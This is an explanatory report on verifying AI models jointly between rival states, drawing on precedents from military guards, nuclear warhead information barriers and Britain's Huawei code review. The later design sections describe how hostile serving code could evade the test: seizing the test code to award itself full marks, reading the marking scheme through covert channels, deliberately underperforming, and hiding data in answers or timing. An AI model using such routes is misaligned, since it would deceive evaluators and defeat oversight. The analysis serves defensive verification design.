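In the autumn of 2008, a self-copying program, or worm, called agent.btz spread through the US military's unclassified and classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote that it had arrived on an infected thumb drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. In a talk summarised by CHDS, a homeland-security centre, he said someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Lynn called the incident "the most significant breach of U.S. military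 computers ever", according to the Associated Press (2010).

Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, interviewed officers who had worked on the clean-up and were less sure. The worm was a variant of a three-year-old program that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. The secret networks were barely connected to the Internet, so the worm would have had difficulty communicating with anyone outside, and it remained unclear whether any data got out.

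The clean-up still took nearly 14 months. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers the military had on its network and could not get an answer in over a month. The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010.

The thumb drive went around the guards, so no guard failed in this case. A guard that accepted only listed document types would normally have rejected an executable program. Guards also help keep connections to the Internet weak, and that weakness may have limited the damage.

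### Discs in 2010

The second breach went in the other direction, taking data out of SIPRNet. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied a large collection of US military reports and diplomatic cables, which the website WikiLeaks published in 2010. A court martial convicted her in 2013. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011) reported that investigators then suspected she had written the files to a compact disc.

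Takai and Ferguson's *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011) explained to the US Senate how this was possible. SIPRNet connected about 2,000 military sites and 400,000 to 500,000 military users. Much of its data had little or no access control beyond the network login. Units in the field relied too heavily on removable media, and the department had little ability to notice unusual behaviour on its classified networks.

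Manning also got data out without defeating a guard. She had permission to use SIPRNet and a machine that could write discs, so even the most sophisticated filter between SIPRNet and the Internet would have made no difference.

The Pentagon then disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet computers. In March 2011, about 12% could still write to it because their users had to move data to coalition networks and weapons. The department put those machines under strict controls, such as designated kiosks where two people had to be present, and its monitoring software reported each write in real time.

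Guards exist for jobs like moving data to an ally's network or a weapon, and Adam lists less use of removable media among the reasons to buy one. When an approved guard is years away, people with urgent transfers will turn to discs. Stricter certification can therefore make each guard safer while causing more data to bypass guards. No published figures show the size of this effect, but the 12% suggests that it was not trivial.

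The enclave would need the same attention to exceptions. Even if its designers sealed every port except the one for the test score, a technician with a service laptop could undo their work. The technician may be there for a good reason, such as installing a security patch.

### Patching a certified guard

A guard left unchanged keeps its certificate but slowly accumulates known flaws, while patching it produces a combination of code that nobody has tested. American policy, according to Adam's briefing, is to patch guards regularly throughout their lives and to send changes back to the laboratory.

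The 2022 memorandum reflects the compromise by asking agencies to install the latest *authorised* patches. An agency could comply fully while running a guard with a flaw attackers knew about, if the laboratory had not yet finished with the patch.

If researchers find flaws faster but patches take just as long to approve, more known flaws are open at once. Suppose researchers find four flaws a year that need a patch, and each patch takes three months to test and authorise. On average, one known flaw is open. If AI raises the number to 40 a year and approval still takes three months, ten are open. To get back to one, the laboratory and the officials would have to test and authorise each patch in about nine days.

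The figures are invented, but Anthropic's Claude has found long-unnoticed bugs in open-source libraries, which suggests that discovery is speeding up. Filters for images and documents often depend on such libraries, and using two independent filters means keeping two sets of libraries up to date. Claude's findings make it hard to defend the assumption that old, widely used code is safe because nobody has found anything wrong with it, though they don't measure how many flaws remain in guards, whose code is mostly secret.

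AI can speed up the repairs too, including updates to a filter's machine-checked proof, but official approval is harder to speed up. ExecutiveBiz reported that agencies could begin approving Everfox's updated High Speed Guard for their own networks only after it finished its latest round of baseline tests.

Rival states would also distrust every patch. State A could offer a patch that closes a known flaw but opens a new one. State B could delay approving a patch because its intelligence service was exploiting the flaw it fixes. Each state would want to examine every change line by line, and would be suspicious if the other pressed for quick approval.

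The enclave has one advantage over a military guard because it can be shut down while a flaw is repaired. A guard that carries ships' positions has to keep working during a crisis, so its owners may accept a known flaw for months. An enclave might run a test for a week and then stay off while both states study a patch. The states could agree in advance to suspend testing if a listed component has a serious flaw, and to resume only when both approve the repair. This would protect the secrets, but it would also let a state that feared a bad result postpone the test by reporting a flaw. The agreement would therefore need a deadline for repairs and a rule for what happens if the states miss it.

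## Joint examination of equipment by rivals

Each military kernel and guard had to satisfy only one government, so nuclear arms control is a closer parallel to the two-state enclave. If Russia declared that a sealed container held plutonium from a warhead, American inspectors could check with a radiation detector, but the detector's full readings would also reveal secrets about the weapon.

The usual solution is an information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that takes in the secret readings and releases only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. Both governments have to accept the same barrier, since one needs it to keep the secret and the other needs it to give the correct result.

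### A pass or fail light

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work on such a device in 1996 under the Trilateral Initiative. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) described the aim as a system for the IAEA to verify nuclear material that the two countries had released from their defence programmes. Some of it would still be in secret forms, such as weapon components.

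The three parties designed an instrument called AVNG, short for attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays. It checks three attributes, which VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* lists as the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its mass. A measurement runs as follows:

1. A gamma-ray detector looks for the energies that plutonium emits.
2. A computer uses the same readings to work out the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapon-grade material. The ratio must be below an agreed threshold.
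3. A neutron counter records how often neutrons arrive in bunches, which depends on the amount of plutonium-240. Together with the ratio, this gives the total mass, which must be above another threshold.
4. The display shows a pass or a fail for each attribute.

*Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* describes a layout in which the detectors and the comparison with the thresholds are entirely inside the barrier. The operator can reach only the display, the controls and the power supply, none of which may carry secret information.

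Three pass-or-fail answers reveal at most three bits about each container, as long as the thresholds stay fixed. If inspectors could choose a new mass threshold before each measurement, they could halve the remaining range each time and narrow the mass to about a thousandth of the original range in ten measurements. The same applies to a pass-or-fail test of an AI model, so the two states would need to fix the pass mark before the test begins.

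### Certification and authentication

The host, the state that owns the plutonium, has to certify the device by satisfying itself that no secret can escape. The inspecting state has to authenticate it by satisfying itself that the light is accurate. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, considered either task fairly straightforward on its own but the combination much harder.

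*Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (2001) defines authentication as assurance that the equipment matches its design, works as designed and has no hidden feature that would pass the wrong material. For example, a dishonest host could add code that turns the light green whenever the operator holds down the start button for three seconds, which ordinary tests would not reveal.

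Each side can trust its check only until the other side handles the device alone. If the inspectors leave it with the host overnight, the host can swap a chip so that the light always turns green. If the host leaves the inspectors alone with it, they can add memory that records the secret readings. Both sides therefore want the last private inspection, which only one can have.

The host usually has the advantage when rivals examine equipment jointly. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, assumed that the host would supply the equipment even when both sides had designed it, because the equipment has to meet the host site's safety and security rules. MacArthur and colleagues thought a host would be restrained from exploiting this advantage because it will be the inspector on the next visit and because the other side can veto a design it does not like. State A would have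 the same advantage if the enclave were in its building, and would face the same restraint if State B's models also had to be tested.

The enclave is harder than a warhead inspection in one respect. A warhead inspector brings no secrets, so each side has one main task. In the enclave, both states have secrets inside the machine and care whether the score is true, so each has to certify that the machine protects its secrets and authenticate the score.

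MacArthur and colleagues also assumed that both sides were committed to the agreement, and did not analyze the case where one side is not. That is a large assumption for rival states, because a government may sincerely support an agreement and still cheat on the part it finds most burdensome.

### Simple parts and spare copies

The two sides look for different faults but want much the same kind of device. Both prefer simple modules that do as little as possible, parts that anyone can inspect, and documents complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. Both also want the device to retain no secrets after it is switched off. Neither will accept a "black box", meaning any part or procedure it does not fully understand.

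The two-state enclave breaks that last rule by design, because the serving code is a black box to State B and the test code is a black box to State A. The states can apply the rule only to what surrounds those programs, such as the kernel, the guard and the hardware.

To deal with the last private inspection, MacArthur and colleagues proposed making several copies:

1. Both sides design the device together.
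2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. Any others go into storage under both sides' seals.
4. At home, the inspectors take their copy apart and compare it with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it on the real object.

The host is still the last to have private access to every copy, but it does not know which one the inspectors will use. Suppose there are ten copies and taking a doctored one apart always exposes it. The host can choose how many to doctor, and it cheats undetected if the copy in use is doctored and all the copies taken home are clean.

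| Copies the inspectors take home | Number the host does best to doctor | Chance that the cheating works | Chance that the inspectors find a doctored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 90% |

If the host tampers with one of the ten copies, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors use it, however many they take home. Taking more copies home mainly makes the host more likely to get caught, which may be enough to deter a state that values the agreement. Ten AI servers would cost far more than ten radiation detectors, although the states could use the spare servers for other purposes after taking some apart.

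The method also requires the inspectors to make sure that nobody touches the chosen copy between the choice and the measurement, in a building that the host controls. Seals and tamper-evident cases help. Afterwards the inspectors cannot take that copy home, because it may still contain traces of the secret. A machine that has held both states' secrets is an even greater problem, since neither state could let the other examine it alone. The two states would have to do all their checking beforehand and then together seal the machine or destroy its memory.

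Another weak point is the assumption that dismantling reveals tampering. Hiding a small change among the billions of transistors in a modern chip is much easier than finding it. Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, argued that further cuts in nuclear arsenals would require measuring systems that both sides trust. He and Moritz Kütt later built a prototype around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, and its makers in the 1970s had no reason to plant a back door for cheating at warhead inspections. This "vintage" approach could work for a small checker that releases a score, but it cannot work for the accelerator chips that run a large model.

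### Testing what nobody may open

Inspectors normally test an instrument by measuring a sample that its designer has not seen. MacArthur and colleagues found this very hard to do with a warhead detector, because the samples would be kilograms of plutonium that belong to the host and stay on its site. They knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host might allow.

Researchers have since looked for tests that need less access. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper by Li, Vavrek and Peisert on detecting tampering in gamma-ray detectors through differential fuzz testing. Fuzz testing feeds a device many varied and unusual inputs, and the differential version compares the responses of two devices that should behave alike.

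One advantage of the enclave is that the two states could test it without putting any secret at risk. They could load a small public model, run a test whose correct score both already know, and repeat this thousands of times with different models and tests. A program that cheats only when it detects the real model would still pass these trials, so the states would have to make the trial runs hard to distinguish from the real one.

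### How the warhead projects ended

The Trilateral Initiative lasted six years and involved 98 joint events (*The Trilateral Initiative*, 2014). Its experts worked out how to verify secret plutonium and drafted a model legal agreement. The US energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the IAEA reviewed the progress in Vienna in September 2001 (IAEA, 2001). The project ended the next year as political interest declined in both countries, and neither placed any weapon plutonium under the system.

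The engineers continued working on AVNG. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States paid for the system and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, built it. VNIIEF demonstrated a working prototype in 2009.

Luke, who worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, concluded from the project that adversaries can design a measuring system together, though it takes a lot of work. The Russians built a barrier with several layers, so that the secret would stay protected if one failed. It closely resembled the earlier American barriers, although the Russians were more comfortable relying on software. Luke thought the barriers were similar because both countries were protecting the same kind of information. The American side's main assurance that AVNG's results were correct came from joint measurements of plutonium samples with known properties, which Luke thought useful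 but not ideal.

The experts met twice a year at first and held monthly calls, but Luke still wished they had communicated more. The project took so long that many of the people working on it left, which delayed it further. He blamed part of the delay on budgets and policymakers. He thought the project had succeeded because the task was so narrow. Both sides had agreed on three attributes and assumed from the start that all three needed protection. Luke dismissed calls for general research into "advanced information barriers" as a waste of resources, because a barrier has to suit particular measurements under a particular agreement.

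If he is right, two states should agree on which tests to run on a model before they design much of the enclave. This would be hard with AI because the tests worth running change as models improve.

The United States had also demonstrated a device to Russian visitors. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes how the Russians chose which sample the Americans would measure again, watched the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and then examined the equipment up close. MacArthur and colleagues classed this as a host-driven design, in which the inspecting side often has very limited opportunities to authenticate the equipment. A visitor who picks one sample and looks over the cabinet learns something but could easily miss a hidden switch.

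### Norwegian inspectors at a British weapons site

Britain and Norway began working together in 2007, the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to collaborate on this research. They ran three exercises between 2008 and 2010 about an invented treaty between "Torland", which had nuclear weapons, and "Luvania", which did not. VERTIC, a non-profit in London, took part as an independent observer, according to Norway and the United Kingdom (2010).

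The last exercise took place at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Norwegians as the inspectors. The two countries' paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), gives a frank account of how badly it went. The hosts withheld the building's plans and described its purpose ambiguously. They would not discuss how the weapon containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their own seals or detector would work on them. Fire and explosives rules reduced the time available. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture and could not rule out that the hosts could fool the detector.

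The two countries were friendly, and their experts had been working together for three years. Even so, the hosts had followed instructions to put security first and to respond to requests instead of offering help. Rival states would probably give their own staff similar instructions.

Norway and the United Kingdom drew a distinction from these exercises between trust, which is an expectation that the other state will behave well, and confidence, which is a state's judgement about its own ability to notice if the other does not. A verification system has to produce confidence even where there is little trust. The two governments warned that inspectors who become familiar with a host may mistake their trust in it for confidence in the procedure.

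The two countries also built an information barrier. They started with cobalt-60 in place of plutonium so that both sides could discuss every technical problem freely, the UK government explained. By 2012 they were measuring plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. In a laboratory, the battery-powered device, built from ordinary commercial parts, could detect whether the proportion of plutonium-239 exceeded a threshold.

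They wrote its software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly language, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read but depends on a complicated compiler, and readable source code is less reassuring if nobody has checked the compiler. Assembly language is tedious to read but corresponds almost directly to the machine code.

In 2015 the two governments still called their barrier a research tool and warned that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. They continued the work in partnership with the United States and Sweden. Several governments have worked on information barriers for about thirty years, but no state has used one to verify another's warheads under a treaty.

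### Huawei's code in Banbury

Britain's examination of Huawei's equipment was far less delicate and much closer to daily use. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied a large share of the equipment in British telephone and broadband networks. Under an agreement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010 to look for weaknesses in its products.

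Huawei owned the centre, but its permanent staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. From 2014 a board oversaw it, with the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Accountants from Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. When the centre moved in 2018, British security teams approved the new building for sensitive work, and Huawei approved it to hold all of the company's source code. A similar building could let State B's examiners read State A's code without taking a copy away, though they would remember what they had read.

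The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) records that 38 people completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the network operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords. Some products ran on an old operating system that kept all its programs in a single memory space. A flaw in one program could therefore expose all the others, which separation kernels are designed to prevent.

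The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. This finding gives only a little reassurance about Huawei's intentions, because a deliberate flaw can look just like a careless one, and an attacker has little reason to add a flaw to code that already has hundreds of accidental ones.

### From source code to running program

The problem at the Banbury centre that matters most for the enclave was that it could not match the source code it had read to the programs running in British networks. A telephone exchange runs a binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from source code. If Huawei had shown the centre one version of the source and built the exchange's program from another, the review would have been worthless.

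A reproducible build solves this problem. The examiner compiles the reviewed source with the same tools and settings as the supplier and compares the result with the program in use. If the two files are identical, their hashes match, and the examiner knows that the program was built from the reviewed source. Ordinary builds often fail this test even when nobody has tampered with the code. A compiler may insert the date, process files in whatever order the disk returns them, or make different choices from one run to the next.

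The British accepted a looser standard called binary equivalence, under which the files could differ as long as someone could explain the differences. Huawei provided four products for a trial. By early 2019 it had produced a repeatable build for one of them, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of the network. The examiners were still validating the other three.

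The trial exposed a disorderly build process. Huawei compiled its products on virtual machines that still contained remnants of earlier work. Some of the tools were long out of date, and some gave different results on different runs. Components with the same version number contained different code. The centre had described many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time. The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks to national security.

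According to the board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei met the standard for eight product builds during 2020 and promised that, from that December, every official release of its network products sold in Britain would meet it. Huawei also fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year. But the board found no overall improvement in the software's quality.

Two states could avoid most of this trouble by requiring reproducible builds from the start. Each would compile the kernel and the guard on its own computers and compare the resulting hash with the one the enclave reports through attestation. Free-software projects already use reproducible builds for thousands of programs. The serving code is harder to check this way, because State B can reproduce the build only if it has the source.

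A matching build also leaves two gaps. It shows where a program came from but, as the board pointed out, not whether the program is secure. It also doesn't rule out a doctored compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that such a compiler can insert a back door into a program whose source is clean, and can pass on this ability to new copies of itself. If both states use that compiler, their builds will match and both will contain the back door. Using two unrelated compilers, or the kind of proof that Klein and colleagues produced for seL4's machine code, would make this attack much harder.

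### Why examination did not save Huawei's place

In October 2022 Britain ordered 35 network operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). In the UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* (2022), ministers cited the poor quality the centre had found, but also risks that no examination of current products could remove. Chinese law could compel Huawei or its employees to act against Britain in future. American sanctions had cut the company off from its usual chipmaking technology, so its new equipment relied on "unknown and untested" tools and components.

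The centre's work continued because Huawei equipment remained in other parts of the network. The order required operators to have that equipment evaluated, and to have each modification evaluated before they installed it. They could install an emergency patch before it was evaluated if they reduced its risks as far as reasonably possible, but needed the government's agreement to keep using it. The enclave would not need this exception, since the two states can pause testing while they study a patch.

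Britain also had bargaining power that State B would lack. Huawei opened its code because it wanted to sell equipment, and Britain could stop buying. State A would open its code only as long as it valued the agreement.

British policy has since moved further towards excluding suppliers. In August, Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers wanted to extend such bans to data centres, energy, health and other sectors, in some cases without naming the supplier.

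### Certificates that cross borders

If each government accepted the other's certificates, neither would have to repeat the other's examinations. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) do this for ordinary commercial products. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records Cyprus joining the arrangement as its 36th member in August 2025. About half the members issue certificates, and the rest only accept them.

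The arrangement covers only light examinations. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* dates the current text to September 2014. Under that text, members accept one another's certificates up to EAL 2, the second-lowest of seven levels. They also accept certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements written jointly by experts from several countries. These profiles cover products such as firewalls, disk encryption and printers, but not separation kernels. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members should treat any other certificate at EAL 3 or above as EAL 2. The German EAL 5+ certificate for the PikeOS separation kernel therefore counts as EAL 2 in Japan.

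The previous version of the arrangement, from 2000, had a higher limit of EAL 4. Even that would not have covered the American evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B, which drew on EAL 6 and 7.

China and Russia are not members and run their own certification systems. Rival states can both belong, since India issues certificates under the arrangement and Pakistan is among the countries that accept them. But an EAL 2 examination involves little more than a review of the product's documents and some basic testing. A government risks very little by accepting one from a rival, particularly for products that will never hold its secrets.

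Under the European agreement SOG-IS (1999), even close allies can refuse each other's certificates for products that will protect classified information. Evaluations at the high levels stay national because evaluators need the source code and detailed designs, which suppliers are reluctant to send abroad, and because the best attacks they could try are often ones that an intelligence agency wants to keep for its own use. For instance, the NSA itself attacked INTEGRITY-178B, and NIAP's public report did not describe how.

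Some governments have also lost interest in certifying products. Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, although it still accepts other members' certificates. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw little demand for evaluations of individual products and thought they mattered less and less to overall security.

Countries generally recognise only their own high-assurance evaluation results, and smart cards are the main exception. The later version of the European agreement, SOG-IS (2010), has an annex on "technical domains", types of product for which members accept certificates above EAL 4. Smart cards are one such domain. Evaluators from the member countries maintain a common list of attacks on the chips and agree on how to score each attack's difficulty, so a high grade from a French laboratory means much the same as one from a German laboratory.

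Two rival states could draw up a similar list of attacks to try on the enclave. Their intelligence services would keep their best attacks off it, so passing the shared tests would only be a minimum requirement, and each state would still want to attack a copy of the machine in private.

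## A worked design for two states' code in one enclave

The closest public precedent for the two-state enclave is a pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August. Two outside evaluators, the non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions. OpenMined, which supplied the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses.

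Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave. It gains no special power over the contents, except that it can switch the machine off.
2. Each party checks the attestation.
3. Each uploads its secret data and its program, and may black out the parts of the program that contain trade secrets.
4. A tool confirms that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
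5. Each party reads the rest of the other's program and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one party or both, as they agreed.

The fourth step works because an AI model's program is mostly a long, possibly secret sequence of standard mathematical operations from public libraries. But the list does not control how long each operation takes, so hostile code could still signal through timing.

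The pilot fell short of this procedure in several ways. Google's serving code used some proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so the tool could not check all of that code. Outsiders cannot rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. A Google service also signs and verifies the attestation report, but State B could not let State A vouch for State A's own machine.

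Scale is a further problem. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion weights at eight bits each would need at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of machines. They found that the computing overhead mattered less than the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, would let evaluators examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers. It therefore adds a controlled exit that limits how much an evaluator can extract, which functions as a guard. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, worked with Pour Demain to implement the design.

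### Proposals for rival governments

These projects rely on the chip's manufacturer and the machine's operator not colluding against a user. Researchers who have governments in mind disagree about what should replace that assumption.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a new trusted device that would hold each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, with a "guarantee processor" controlling everything that goes in and out. The enclosure would erase its secrets if anyone tried to open it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect existing commercial designs to be too weak for this purpose and suggest open designs, with seL4 as one possible component. If rival blocs still cannot agree on a processor, each could supply its own, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different outputs.

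In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya thinks researchers should put very little effort into general-purpose chips that two rivals could both trust. A factory can sabotage a chip without adding any components, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and even an electron microscope may not reveal the change. In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only its own processors, and the two jointly inspect much simpler things, such as optical fibres, one-way links and the walls of the room.

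Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take a position between these. They think security features inside AI chips could eventually give the clearest view of how the chips are used, but they warn of unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers. They want governments to build alternatives, including small clusters that both sides physically secure.

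Cankaya's objection is persuasive for accelerators, which are too complex for any joint inspection. It is weaker for a device that only checks a short result, and with the two-processor option, even that device doesn't need a chip that both states trust.

Some of this work draws on military equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that rewrites and re-times all traffic leaving a data centre, and cites the military network gateways of the German company Infodas as a precedent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites work on data diodes and warhead verification. Trask and colleagues cite nothing on guards or separation kernels, and they list no separation kernel among the pilot's software.

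### Boxes and arrows

A MILS diagram for the enclave has two boxes for untrusted programs. One holds State A's serving code and weights, and the other holds State B's test code and questions. Three more boxes hold guards that control the traffic, and a separation layer underneath keeps all five apart.

Before the test, each state loads an encrypted package into its own box, and the loading channels then close. After that, the separation layer permits only these flows:

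| Permitted flow | What may cross | What the guard checks |
|---|---|---|
| Test code → question guard → serving code | All the questions, once | Plain text, number of questions, length of each |
| Serving code → answer guard → test code | One answer to each question, once | Plain text, fixed length, fixed delivery time |
| Test code → release guard → both states | The result, once | Agreed format and range, fixed release time |

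The serving code has no channel to the outside. The test code runs before and after the serving code but never alongside it, which keeps switches between the two rare enough for time protection. This order rules out tests in which the evaluator picks each question after reading the previous answer. It also makes AI agents difficult to test, because they need many exchanges with their surroundings.

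Each state needs something different from each box:

| Box | State A needs it to | State B needs it to |
|---|---|---|
| Serving code | Run the model correctly | Run the declared model at full effort |
| Test code | Mark the answers honestly | Ask and mark the questions correctly |
| Question guard | Block input designed to take over the serving code | Deliver the questions unchanged |
| Answer guard | Deliver the answers unchanged | Block input designed to take over the test code |
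| Release guard | Release the result and nothing else | Release the result and nothing else |
| Separation layer | Close every other path to the weights | Close every other path to the questions |

Neither state can verify the first two boxes by reading the other's code, so both need outside evidence about them. Both must fully examine the other four boxes. INTEGRITY-178B's certificate would not be enough for the separation layer, because it was granted on the assumption that the programs running on top deserved some trust.

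The serving code has to read the questions because, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains, a model's computation needs full access to its inputs and outputs. The design can only stop State A's program from passing the questions on.

The answer guard protects the test as well as State B's secrets. If the serving code took over the test code, it could give itself full marks. It could also read the marking scheme through a covert channel, without any data leaving the machine. State B can prevent the serving code from reading the scheme by loading it encrypted and releasing the key only after the serving code has stopped. That requires one more inward channel, which both states would have to list and guard.

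### When neither state ranks above the other

An ordinary military guard has to prevent leaks in only one direction. Data moving from a Secret network to a Top Secret one may carry malicious code, but it cannot reveal anything the Top Secret side is not allowed to know. The designer can therefore concentrate on leaks from Top Secret to Secret and ignore covert channels that only carry information the other way.

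The two-state enclave has no such direction. A question to the serving code is State B's secret, and the answer may contain State A's. Every flow therefore needs a check for secrets and a check for malicious content. A data diode between the two programs would solve only half the problem, because the direction it leaves open also carries secrets. The NRL Pump addresses only what High's replies reveal to Low, so it would need a counterpart facing the other way.

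A Trojan horse on a military network needs an accomplice on the less secret side to receive what it leaks. In the enclave, each program's own government can play that role. State B's test code can try to hide State A's secrets in the result, and State A's serving code can hide State B's questions there by getting chosen answers wrong. If the machine is in State A's building, the serving code can also leak in other ways. For example, it could compute more to send a 1 and less to send a 0 while State A watches the electricity meter.

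Cankaya considers radio signals and power lines the fastest such routes out of a data centre. He thinks engineers can realistically push them below about a thousand bits per second, but not to zero. That limit is far too high for the enclave. If State B has 200 questions of 300 characters each, all 480,000 bits would leak in eight minutes at a thousand bits per second.

Cankaya asks for stricter protection in rooms where one state's devices process the other's secrets, and notes that such a room might hold only three racks of equipment. The states could also disconnect the machine from mains power and run it on a battery. A server with eight accelerators draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a battery of 10 to 15 kilowatt-hours would run it for an hour.

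Crashes can also carry information. If State A can see when the serving code fails, the code can send it about 7.7 bits by failing after a particular one of the 200 questions, or not at all. The machine should therefore report a failure only at the scheduled release time, and only as "no result".

### How much a result can carry

If a result has N possible values, a hostile program that controls it can convey at most log₂ N bits. For n separate scores with k possible values each, the limit is n × log₂ k. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so 200 such scores can carry 200 × log₂ 101, or about 1,330 bits.

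| Result for 200 tests | Most it can carry | What State B gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A score from 0 to 100 for each test | About 1,330 bits | The answers themselves |
| Pass or fail for each test | 200 bits | The difference between a near miss and a complete failure |
| Number passed in each of ten topics | About 44 bits | Which tests the model failed |
| Total number passed | About 7.7 bits | Which topics it failed |
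| One verdict | 1 bit | How close it came to the pass mark |

None of these results endangers the weights, because a trillion weights at eight bits each would take about six billion of the longest reports. But one of those reports, at 1,330 bits, could carry five 256-bit keys. A 200-bit report under the second option is too short to carry one of these keys, but it could carry 25 characters of text.

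State B loses relatively little information by moving from scores to passes if most questions have a clear right answer. It loses more on tests such as writing a working program, where a model that gets nine steps out of ten right is much more capable than one that gets none.

Releasing only topic counts makes deliberate underperformance harder to notice. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones looks suspicious, but State B can see this pattern only if it knows the result of each test. The test code could partly make up for this by comparing results on easy and hard questions inside the enclave and releasing one extra bit to report a suspicious pattern. State B would have to choose the comparison beforehand and could not investigate unexpected patterns.

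A single verdict also hides faults in the test. If an error in the marking scheme failed every chemistry answer, separate counts for the ten topics would show a zero for chemistry, but a verdict would show nothing unusual. Nor does a verdict show whether the result could be due to chance. Suppose the two states agree that a model is too dangerous if it solves at least 120 of the 200 problems. A model that solves such problems 55% of the time has about a 9% chance of reaching 120. If State B knew that the total was 121, it could ask for another test, but the verdict would be "too dangerous" whether the total was 121 or 200.

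These limits apply to each report separately. A verdict that can also be "no result" has three possible values and carries up to 1.6 bits, so twelve monthly tests could release 19 bits in a year. The states should agree on a yearly total and count failed runs towards it.

Releasing the model's written answers would be much worse. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that a hostile server can hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word) even when an inspector recomputes the output to check it, and up to about 17 bits without the check. If each of the 200 answers has 500 tokens, the server could hide about 10,000 bits with the check and up to about 1.7 million without it.

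One verdict per test is probably too little for State B to act on. Ten topic counts seem a reasonable starting point, because they total 44 bits, which is too few to hold a key but enough to show where a model is strong.

### What the accelerators share

The separation layer must ensure that nothing but the result can leave the enclave, since the limits on the result are otherwise ineffective. For the test to be fair, it must also prevent the serving code from reading the marking scheme. The layer has to do this on hardware that was not chosen for security. AI accelerators read and write memory directly, which seL4's proof excludes and the NSA's 2005 guidance allowed only under strict conditions. Programs that use an accelerator also share its caches and other circuits.

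Nvidia sells a feature that divides one accelerator into isolated partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a covert channel between these partitions that uses the hardware for moving data between the accelerator and the main processor. The channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% of the bits wrong, or 15,500 with about 5% wrong. If the errors are random, correcting them leaves about 7,500 or 11,000 usable bits per second, respectively. At 7,500 bits per second, a 256-bit key would leak in about a thirtieth of a second, and State B's 480,000 bits of questions in about a minute.

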